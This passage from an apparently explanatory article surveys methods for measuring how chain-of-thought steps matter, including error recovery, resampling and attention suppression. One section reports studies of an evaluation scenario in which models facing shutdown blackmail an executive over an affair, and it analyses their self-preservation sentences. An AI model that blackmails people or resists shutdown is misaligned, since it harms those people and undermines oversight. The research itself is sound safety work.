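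Correction rates also depend heavily on the kind of error. GPT-4 corrected 95% of errors in numbers that it could look up earlier in the text, but only 26% of calculation errors when the wrong value appeared twice. Keeping later text can therefore preserve the result of a deleted step, but it can also reinforce a false result that the text repeats.

Models recovered from larger errors more often. When Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number instead of 1, GPT-4's recovery rate rose from 79% to 98% and Llama-3's from 32% to 79%. Adding random typos by replacing ten characters in the text before the error raised Claude's rate from 70% to 99%, almost entirely through silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues had predicted an increase, reasoning that noise in the text is a sign that it may contain other mistakes.

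They conclude that visible and silent recovery have distinct mechanisms, because the same change affects them differently. For example, with larger errors, GPT-4 made more visible recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude made more silent ones. The two kinds of recovery are clearly separate, but the direction of the difference varies between models, so we can infer little from it about what the mechanisms are.

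### From $89 back to $33

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran a similar test on 13 models, including several from late 2025. They gave each model the opening steps of a GSM8K solution, damaged in one of five ways, and asked it to finish the solution. In one of their published examples, Gemini 3 Flash recovered completely.

In the problem, Patricia has $60, three times as much as Jethro, and Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro. The question is how much they have together.

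1. The solution given to the model works out that Jethro has $20 and that twice this is $40. It then says that Carmen has 40 − 7 = $89.
2. Gemini starts again from the question and divides 60 by 3 to get Jethro's $20.
3. It doubles the 20, subtracts 7 and gets $33 for Carmen. In a note, it calls the $89 a typo.
4. It takes Patricia's $60 from the question.
5. It adds 20, 33 and 60 and answers $113, which is correct.

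With the false value, the total would have been $169. As with the 408 in the theatre problem, counting changed answers would miss the importance of Carmen's line. Recovery was possible because the question was intact and contains everything needed to recalculate the 33. Mistral Large, given the same damaged text, also recalculated the 33 but never said which number had been wrong.

Other models did not recover. In a problem about buttons, the damaged solution contains the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The table gives some of the models' accuracy with the clean and the damaged text.

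| Model | Arithmetic error | Skipped steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 78% → 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 92% → 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 98% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 98% → 98% |

Each figure rests on 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Averaged over all 13 models, an arithmetic error lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, while skipped steps lowered it by 2. The weaker models often copied the wrong number, which they couldn't do when the number was missing and had to be computed.

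In the skipped-steps test, the shortened solutions end with "Therefore, the answer is:", which prompts an immediate answer. Ministral 3B gave one and got it wrong, putting Rachel's age at 17 instead of 19. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead wrote out the missing steps before it answered, so an unchanged score can't show that the models did the missing work silently. In the published Claude example, the text it received already contained the right answer, 20 hours, so its answer alone would not show that it had rebuilt anything.

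Among the other kinds of damage, irrelevant extra sentences had almost no effect, and false claims about what the problem's author thinks lowered scores by 3 points on average. Changing the units lowered scores by 9 points, but some of those failures are debatable. For instance, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for answering 9,600 seconds when the question asked for minutes and the expected answer was 160.

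### Do models correct their own reasoning?

The GSM8K solutions were written by people, and a model may treat its own text differently. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for example by switching multiplication to division or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model then continued as though it had written the error itself.

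All seven models sometimes recovered, but most usually failed. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88% to 9% for the 12-billion-parameter Nemo and from 96% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell only from 96% to 89%. The paper calls self-correction "robust", but that description fits R1 much better than the other models.

QwQ-32B Preview, another reasoning model, got 66% right when it continued its own damaged opening but only 24% when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues noticed that it often didn't start its usual self-checking when the text it was continuing was in a style unlike its own. Whether an edit resembles the model's own writing therefore affects the measured recovery, which matters for the resampling methods in the next section.

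### Seven interventions at five points

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the most detailed test of reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that every model had already solved (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They cut each model's own chain of thought after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, damaged it at the cut and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct.

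The seven interventions range from harmless to adversarial. The table gives average recovery scores in mathematics for four of the models, for cuts at 10% and 90%, in that order. The two Distill models learned to reason by imitating R1.

| Intervention | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 85.1 → 96.2 | 99.0 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 |
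| Paraphrase of the chain so far | 79.1 → 94.5 | 81.3 → 96.9 | 99.5 → 99.7 | 99.1 → 99.1 |
| Random characters in the last step | 80.2 → 92.8 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 98.5 → 97.8 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 → 83.1 | 98.0 → 99.1 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 84.7 → 76.5 |
| Wrong step | 81.6 → 93.3 | 98.8 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 99.4 → 98.7 |
| Invented mathematical fact | 82.9 → 93.7 | 99.0 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 98.3 |
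| Start of an unrelated chain of thought | 82.5 → 87.4 | 91.8 → 98.8 | 48.7 → 80.4 | 96.6 → 87.7 |

Most scores are high, and early damage usually does more harm than late damage. One reason may be that an early cut leaves the model more of the solution to write, and so more chances to make a mistake. However, irrelevant text hurt QwQ-32B more when it came late. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from nearly everything except the start of an unrelated reasoning chain, which made it fail about half the time at the 10% mark.

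The row for a correct step is the closest thing to a control, since a correct step should not mislead the model. After an early cut, the smallest model scored only 85.1 with a correct step and 81.6 with a wrong one, so most of its failures after a wrong step probably come from ordinary sampling randomness. The pattern is the same in science, where the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91% after an early cut whether the added text was a correct step or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

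The interventions also differ in what they remove. In every case the model must rewrite whatever came after the cut. The Wikipedia paragraph and the unrelated opening also replace the step at the cut, so the model may have to work out that step again. The wrong step and the invented fact are only added, so a model can recover by ignoring them. High scores on these additions therefore show that the models can reject a bad step, not that they can re-derive a missing one.

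Larger models generally recovered better. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted five wrong steps into the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each. The smallest model's score fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five, while QwQ-32B stayed at 99%. In another test, one model continued a damaged chain that another had started, and recovery depended much more on the model that continued than on the quality of the text it continued from. QwQ-32B reached 97% with chains from the smallest model, while the smallest model reached only 67% with chains from QwQ-32B.

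### Doubt and paraphrase

Recoveries often begin with an expression of doubt. After a Wikipedia paragraph about the American Civil War was inserted into its reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its problem about a two-digit number. In undamaged chains, about 15% of sentences express doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

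Paraphrasing instead lowered the share to about 7%, and the models kept the more confident style as they continued. Several models also did worse after a paraphrase than after an outright error, although the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content. An automated check rated 93% of the paraphrased mathematics chains equivalent to the originals, so lost content can explain only part of the drop in performance.

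Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central recovery mechanism. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after the intervention in the logic problems. At the 10% mark, this raised scores by 21 points for unrelated chains but by only 3 for paraphrases. The small gain for paraphrases suggests that missing doubt only partly explains the harm they do, or that a single word is not enough to restore doubt.

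### The cost of an unchanged answer

A model that recovers may need much more text to reach the same answer. Von Recum and colleagues compared each chain's length before and after the intervention, excluding the inserted text. Inserting a wrong step lengthened chains by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by 53% to 665%. Paraphrasing shortened them by about 60% in several models.

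The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote chains about five times as long after both wrong and correct steps, so the interruption itself seems to have caused the extra length. Its longer chains inflate the study's averages across models, such as the 41% to 68% increase for wrong steps.

Recovering from a deletion can take far more work when a model solves a task in many separate actions. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) deleted the reasoning history of models that solve tasks through a series of calls. One model kept succeeding because it worked out the lost content again. This took one extra call on one task but raised the number of calls from 6 to 410 on another. Success rates alone would show no effect on either task.

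Other models in the same study didn't recover. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-14B got stuck repeating calls in 66% of runs when the deletions began partway through a session, compared with 23% when its history was missing from the start. Another model ended with the wrong result, and its log showed no sign of trouble. The effect of a deletion can therefore depend as much on how a particular model handles missing text as on how important the text was.

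### When the disturbance continues

Researchers edit the text once and then let the model continue undisturbed. They can also disturb the activations inside the network throughout a long answer. Both kinds of compensation are then possible, because later components can respond within each forward pass and the model can react to what it has already written.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream at every new token:

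new residual stream = old residual stream + strength × direction

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Models were asked for a simple explanation while being steered towards an unrelated concept. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, though the new attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

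Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and the restart improved the answer in about half of these, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models in the study stayed below 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Llama-3.3-70B has no special training in long reasoning, and the study included no reasoning models.

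McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model was responding to the steering or to the text it had produced. When they gave the same model the off-topic openings without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

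The preceding text may not fully explain how the model stays on topic after it restarts. In 447 successful recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance. Steered text scored 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 without one, so on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may provide better context than a generic passage, or that internal mechanisms may also help. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the 447 cases were chosen for having recovered.

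There is some direct evidence that the model's internal components contribute to restarts. Twenty-six autoencoder components differed in activity between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random components with similar activity did not lower the rate of successful recovery. Most restarts still occurred, and the experiment can't show whether the 26 components play only a small part or other components compensated for their removal.

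McKenzie and colleagues distinguish these recoveries from the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate without any sign in the text. Their main measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that drift back to the topic without comment. They also tried a broader automated measure, but it gave gradual changes much higher scores than human readers did, and they left it out of their results. The rate of silent recovery in steered models is therefore still unknown.

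## How can a removed idea be kept from returning in later sentences?

Models often write deleted content again, so measuring what an idea contributed requires runs in which it never comes back. Bogdan and colleagues took two steps towards this in *Thought Anchors*, and a largely overlapping team, Macar and colleagues, added a third a few months later in *Thought Branches*.

### Resampling from one sentence onward

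Take a chain of thought with sentences S₁, S₂ and so on. To score sentence Sᵢ, a researcher needs two sets of rollouts, usually 100 in each:

- **Kept:** the chain up to and including Sᵢ stays, and the model writes the rest.
- **Resampled:** the chain stays only up to the sentence before Sᵢ. The model writes a replacement, Tᵢ, and then the rest.

Each set does double duty, because the rollouts that keep one sentence are also the rollouts that resample the next. The score compares the answers in the two sets:

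resampling importance = D_KL[p(answer | Sᵢ resampled) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If an answer appears only after resampling, Q(a) is zero and the divergence is infinite, so estimates from finite samples need some smoothing.

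One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. This is wrong, because the leading 6 needs only three. From the sixth to the twelfth sentence, the share of rollouts that reached the right answer, 19, fell steadily. In the thirteenth sentence the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Forced answering doesn't show this rise, presumably because the model has only started the calculation and doesn't have its result yet.

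### Replacements that say the same thing

When a model fills the gap left by a sentence, it often writes nearly the same sentence again. Such a rollout contains no deletion at all. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning from the original, which they write as Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ:

counterfactual importance = D_KL[p(answer | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)]

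A small separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is used to compare meanings. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in the dataset.

How much this filter removes depends on the kind of sentence. Plans and expressions of doubt were often replaced by something different, while calculations and restatements of the problem mostly came back in similar words. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that keep coming back. But with enough rollouts, at least, it should underestimate their importance, because near-copies of the original make the two answer distributions more similar.

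With the filter, plans and doubts had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, both in the 14-billion-parameter model and in a smaller one based on Llama. Forced answering had ranked calculations highest. Both rankings can be right, because a calculation may change what the model can answer at that moment even though the plan before it had already determined that the model would do the calculation.

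Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. This is most likely to happen with calculations, so the low scores for calculations are among the least certain.

Another weakness of the filter is that it inspects only one position. In the theatre problem, the model might replace "17 × 24 = 408" with "First I need the number of seats" and do the multiplication in the next sentence. This rollout would pass the filter even though it still computes the product.

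*Thought Anchors* already contains a tool for finding such returns. To measure how one sentence affects another, Bogdan and colleagues search every rollout for the sentence most similar to a chosen later one, and count a match if the similarity is high enough. The effect is the difference in how often matches occur:

effect of Sᵢ on a later sentence = p(later sentence appears | Sᵢ kept) − p(later sentence appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

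For instance, one problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Summing up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recount by 0.22. Searching in the same way for the deleted sentence itself shows whether its content has returned.

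### Cutting again where the idea comes back

Macar and colleagues use this search to delete an idea repeatedly. Their algorithm takes a target sentence Sᵢ, a similarity threshold τ and a maximum number of rounds K:

1. Set a counter k to 0 and place the cut just before Sᵢ.
2. Discard everything after the cut and let the model write a new continuation.
3. Compare every new sentence with Sᵢ and find the most similar one.
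4. If its similarity is above τ, the idea has returned. Add 1 to k, move the cut to just before that sentence, and go back to step 2 unless k has reached K.
5. If no sentence is above τ, the model has dropped the idea, so stop.
6. The sentence's resilience is k.

In an invented run on the theatre problem, the target is "17 × 24 = 408". After the first cut, the model writes "First I need the number of seats" and then multiplies, so k becomes 1. The second cut removes the multiplication but leaves the sentence before it. The model multiplies again, so k becomes 2. After the third cut, it writes "That's roughly 400 seats" and subtracts 380 from 400. If this estimate falls below the threshold, the resilience is 2.

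The algorithm always compares new sentences with the original target, so an idea that has drifted into something else doesn't count as present. The result of a single run varies by chance, so a stable score requires an average over many runs. If the idea has the same probability r of returning after every cut, and K is large, the average resilience is r/(1 − r). This gives 1 for an idea that returns half the time and 4 for one that returns 80% of the time.

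The runs that end without the idea supply the data for a stricter measure of importance:

counterfactual++ importance = D_KL[p(answer | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)]

The condition now covers the replacement and every later sentence in the chain.

### From 0.01 to 0.41

An invented example shows how much the stricter condition can change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 90% of rollouts end in A when a certain sentence is in the chain. The researcher then deletes that sentence once and collects 100 rollouts in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning.

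| Rollouts | Number | Answer A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Sentence deleted once | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| – idea returns later | 80 | 74 | 92.5% |
| – idea never returns | 20 | 11 | 55% |

Counterfactual importance uses all 100 rollouts after the deletion:

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.01 nats

Two samples of 100 rollouts from the very same distribution would differ by about this much on average, so the sentence looks irrelevant. Counterfactual++ importance uses only the 20 rollouts from which the idea is absent:

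0.55 × ln(0.55/0.90) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10) ≈ 0.41 nats

The higher figure is also much less certain. With 11 out of 20, the true share of A could plausibly be between 34% and 74%. Even if the 90% were known exactly, the divergence could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Reasons for blackmail

The main application is a scenario that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. At 4:53 pm, Alex learns that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 pm and replace it with another system. Alex also learns that Johnson is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Such sentences seem to state the motive.

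Macar and colleagues tested this with four open reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, planning or self-preservation.

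Counterfactual importance, the single-deletion measure, was similar for all kinds of sentence, so it could not identify the ones that led to blackmail.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience to repeated deletion in all four models and stopped returning after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If 90% of rollouts led to blackmail, 0.003 nats would correspond to a change of roughly two percentage points. Plans to blackmail were harder to remove and had higher importance once removed. Sentences that identified the affair as leverage also scored higher than self-preservation sentences.

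"Low resilience" is relative here. By the formula above, an average of one to four rounds would mean that statements about survival returned after 50% to 80% of cuts, so a researcher who deleted such a statement only once would still find it in many of the rollouts.

In a second experiment that supports the result, Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into chains of thought instead of removing them, and the blackmail rate barely changed. This test doesn't depend on selecting runs in which an idea did not return.

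In the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR 2026, Macar and colleagues conclude that such sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They are more careful in the discussion, where they call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation is at work in the models, because what a model writes may not match what it represents internally.

The careful version has better support because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, where the model can draw on them at every later token. The experiment therefore tests whether writing the sentence makes a difference, and it would not detect a motive that the model takes directly from the prompt.

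### Sentences the model could have written itself

The method relies on replacements generated by the model itself. Many earlier experiments instead inserted text written by a researcher or another model. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have.

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences by inserting ones that might deter the model from blackmail or from exposing Kyle to others, which they call whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and chose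 those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy insertions usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy insertions had larger and more consistent effects, and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The researchers first used the five positions in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

They also classified whether the model, in the text immediately around each insertion, ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the acknowledgments.

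| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 26% | 64% | 26% | 71% | 24% | 50% |
| Handwritten | 25% | 65% | 14% | 79% | 9% | 65% |
| Same model, other context | 28% | 62% | 18% | 78% | 23% | 49% |
| On-policy | 11% | 67% | 7% | 87% | 32% | 55% |

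In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. But they shifted their plans only slightly more often after on-policy sentences, so their immediate reactions don't explain why the final outcomes differed so much. Perhaps the shifts after off-policy sentences were more often temporary.

The results were less clear in mathematics. The model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, yet on-policy sentences had a slightly stronger local effect, scoring 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.5 to 3.6 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that handwritten corrections can work well in mathematics because mathematical corrections depend less on context. On-policy edits may therefore have an advantage only in some kinds of task.

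In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy edits to error correction, in which unfamiliar text prompts the model to ignore or overwrite it. Other evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which one of the assistant's replies came from a different source. When the models simply continued the conversation, they almost never flagged the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. A model might still give less weight to text that it doesn't flag. But in the experiment by Silver and colleagues, QwQ-32B Preview corrected errors less often when another model had written the opening, which counts against the explanation.

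On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more relevant to the model's plan. In one on-policy example, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. After "However, that's speculative" was inserted, the model turned to writing to the board instead. An off-policy "But I'm not sure", inserted after a statement about who could start the wipe, had no clear target, and the model ignored it. Macar and colleagues also used the model's own token probabilities to help choose off-policy sentences, but these still worked less well than on-policy ones. Relevance could also explain this result, since a probable sentence may not address anything specific in the plan.

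### Runs in which the idea stayed away

The main objection to counterfactual++ importance is that the researcher doesn't randomly assign which rollouts have the idea and which lack it. Whether the idea returns depends on what the model writes after the deletion, and that text may affect the answer in other ways. This objection follows from the measure's definition, and Macar and colleagues don't list it among their limitations.

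Suppose that in the invented example, after the deletion, 80 of the 100 rollouts calculate carefully and 20 make a rough estimate. The idea is less useful for an estimate, so it returns less often in those 20 rollouts, and they usually reach the wrong answer whether it returns or not.

| Approach | Rollouts | Idea never returns | Of these, answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful calculation | 80 | 8 | 7 |
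| Rough estimate | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Of the 20 rollouts without the idea, 11 still answer A, so the score is still 0.41. But 60% of the 20 are estimates, compared with 20% of all rollouts. If each approach were weighted by its frequency among all rollouts, the share of A without the idea would be 77%, and the divergence would be only 0.07. Most of the apparent effect of losing the idea comes from the difference in how often each approach is used.

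Repeated resampling can reduce this bias. When the idea returns in a careful calculation, the algorithm keeps the calculation up to that point and rewrites only what follows, so careful runs remain in the sample. But this also pushes the model into continuations it would rarely produce there. The published formula describes selecting among rollouts, whereas the algorithm produces them by repeatedly cutting and resampling. The two can give different scores for the same sentence, so a study should state which one it used.

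Selection is especially troublesome for plans. A model that blackmails Kyle will usually have written a plan to do so somewhere in its reasoning. Requiring that no such plan appears after the cut excludes most runs that could end in blackmail, so the plan gets a high score almost automatically. The plan may still be a real cause, but a sentence that merely announces a decision the model has already made would also score high.

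In a separate study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a negative decision 99% of the time but had a minuscule causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. They measured that effect by comparing rollouts before and after the sentence, without requiring its content to stay out of later sentences. The low score for self-preservation is less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can threaten Kyle without writing about its own survival.

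### When two sentences count as the same idea

Everything after the first step depends on a similarity threshold, and the median is a crude choice because it classifies about half of all replacements as different, regardless of meaning. If a model mostly paraphrases itself, the median is high and some paraphrases count as new ideas. Sentences with little in common can count as the same if the replacements vary widely, because the median is then low. A resilience of 3 may therefore mean different things in different datasets.

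Embeddings also measure general similarity of meaning, which can differ from what matters in an argument. "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" are nearly the same sentence, but they lead to different answers. "Every seat taken would mean 408 people" might fall below the threshold even though it contains the product. And if the model works out the product without writing it, comparing sentences won't detect it. So a run without a match shows only that the idea didn't return in similar words.

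Text length also creates a bias, because the algorithm looks for the best match among all the new sentences and a longer continuation has more chances of an accidental match. If each unrelated sentence had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a continuation of 100 sentences would contain at least one false match 63% of the time. Sentences early in a chain would then seem more resilient than late ones because more text follows them, and the runs that pass the strict filter would tend to be short.

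These points about the threshold are also inferences that the published papers don't test. A researcher could check some of them by varying the threshold, comparing sentences at similar positions, and having people read a sample of the runs that supposedly lack the idea. Running the procedure on sentences known to be irrelevant would also help. If permanently removing those sentences also produced large scores, the filter would be responsible.

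### The price of a score

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. A rollout from a random point generates about half a chain. At 100 rollouts per sentence, scoring every sentence of an average chain in *Thought Anchors* therefore takes roughly 30 million tokens, about 7,000 times the length of the chain.

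Keeping an idea out takes more computation than deleting it once. If the idea returns in 80% of rollouts, a researcher who discards those rollouts needs about 500 to obtain 100 without it. If it returns in 99%, the researcher needs about 10,000. The most persistent ideas therefore require the most rollouts to test, and they are also the ones for which a single deletion is most misleading.

The hiring study used a design that needed less compute. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of positive decisions. Reminders that the decision was only about an interview raised that rate for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. This design gives reliable averages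 for common kinds of sentence, but it doesn't test whether a removed idea returns.

### Later criticism and alternatives

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) contains the most detailed published criticism. In it, Du, Hoyle and colleagues object that the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the answers change but not in which direction. If half of the rollouts originally answer A, a rise to 80% and a fall to 20% both score 0.19 nats. The divergence can also grow because of answers that don't matter to the researcher. If only A matters, and it stays at 60% while B falls from 30% to 10% and C rises from 10% to 30%, the score is still 0.22 nats. Both objections also apply to counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same divergence.

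Du and colleagues also repeat the warning that filtering by similarity gives noisy estimates when few replacements differ from the original. Counterfactual++ importance has a stricter condition, so its estimates should be even noisier unless repeated cuts produce enough runs.

They propose to measure a step's advantage instead, a concept from reinforcement learning:

advantage = p(original answer | step kept) − p(original answer | step resampled)

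The measure can be positive or negative, and it needs no similarity filter. Researchers can also use the probability of a correct answer instead of the probability of the original answer. Du and colleagues run 50 rollouts at each step and look for points where the probability jumps to a new level and stays there. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that the jump exceeds 10 percentage points. In one chain, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A similar-sounding remark earlier in the chain had no effect.

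Advantage doesn't solve the problem of returning ideas. In the invented example, keeping the sentence raises the share of A by at most five points, so the sentence would not count as consequential. Du and colleagues accept this. They describe a model that is evaluating a logical expression and can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression then has an advantage of zero, even if the answer logically depends on it. They consider zero correct because we learn nothing new from the step about where the model will end up. Advantage thus measures how much writing the step changed the model's likely outcome, while counterfactual++ importance is meant to measure how much the model needs the step's content.

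*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that resampling takes a lot of compute and isn't local, because it rewrites the rest of the chain instead of explaining the text the model produced. It also says that resampling doesn't link individual steps to one another, but this overlooks the sentence-to-sentence measure in *Thought Anchors*. The point about locality is sound, since a fixed chain is the right thing to study when explaining one particular answer. Suppressing attention to a sentence is one way to do this without generating new text.

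Other researchers have responded to redundancy by changing what they delete. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps, with the rest of the chain intact, revealed little. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the rest of the chain even without an important step. Its main experiments instead remove everything except a chosen group of steps and test whether that group is enough. This prevents the other steps from supplying the missing content, but it shows only whether a group is sufficient, and two different groups can both be sufficient.

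*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupts a step, lets the model write a new continuation, and scores the step by how often a previously correct solution then fails. It treats a low score as a sign that the step may be redundant or dispensable. The score can't distinguish a dispensable step from one that the model wrote again, whereas counterfactual++ importance is meant to capture that difference. When the researchers pruned low-scoring steps from the solutions to ten questions, the average score of the remaining reasoning rose from 0.41 to 0.88. Removing low scores raises an average even if the other scores stay the same. The pruned steps may also have helped the model recover, so that removing them made the remaining steps harder to replace.

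## Can a step's influence be cut off without rewriting the text?

Researchers can leave the reasoning chain as it is and stop the model from using one sentence of it, instead of resampling everything after a cut. Because the model writes no new text, it can't write the step again. Scoring a sentence takes one forward pass over the existing text instead of 100 rollouts.

### Hiding a sentence from everything after it

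An attention head gives every visible token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. Attention suppression sets the scores of one sentence's tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. Bogdan and colleagues do this in all layers and heads:

1. Run the model on the finished chain and save its predictions for the next token at every position.
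2. Run it on the same text again, but prevent every token after sentence Sᵢ from attending to Sᵢ.
3. At each later position, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions.
4. Take the logarithm of each divergence and average it over the tokens of a later sentence Sⱼ.

This average is the effect of Sᵢ on Sⱼ. Repeating the procedure for every sentence gives a map of which sentences depend on which. One mapped chain comes from the base-16 problem, where the model first settles on 20. Sentence 12, where the model decides to double-check the 20, strongly affects sentence 43, where it gets the conflicting result of 19. Sentence 12 also affects sentence 66, where the model explains the conflict by noting that leading zeros don't count. Sentence 32, where the model arrives at the decimal value 419,430, strongly affects sentence 59, where it rechecks and confirms that value.

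The method assumes that next-token predictions capture what a sentence means, and that hiding a sentence doesn't disturb the model so much that its predictions become meaningless. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the map with one from resampling, which needs neither assumption. The two maps were positively correlated in 19 of 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects. The correlation suggests that the two methods measure something in common, but it is too low to justify much trust in the score of any one pair of sentences.

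### Deleting a step and keeping the rest

AttriCoT, the method proposed in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes a step from the model's input but keeps all the later text. It then measures how much less probable that text has become:

score of step j = average of ln P(token | preceding text) over the tokens of step j

importance of i for j = score of j with i present − score of j with i deleted

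The paper fits a linear model to get these values, but with one deletion at a time and no regularization, the fit gives exactly this difference. A step is usually a paragraph. AttriCoT scores the parts of the question the same way.

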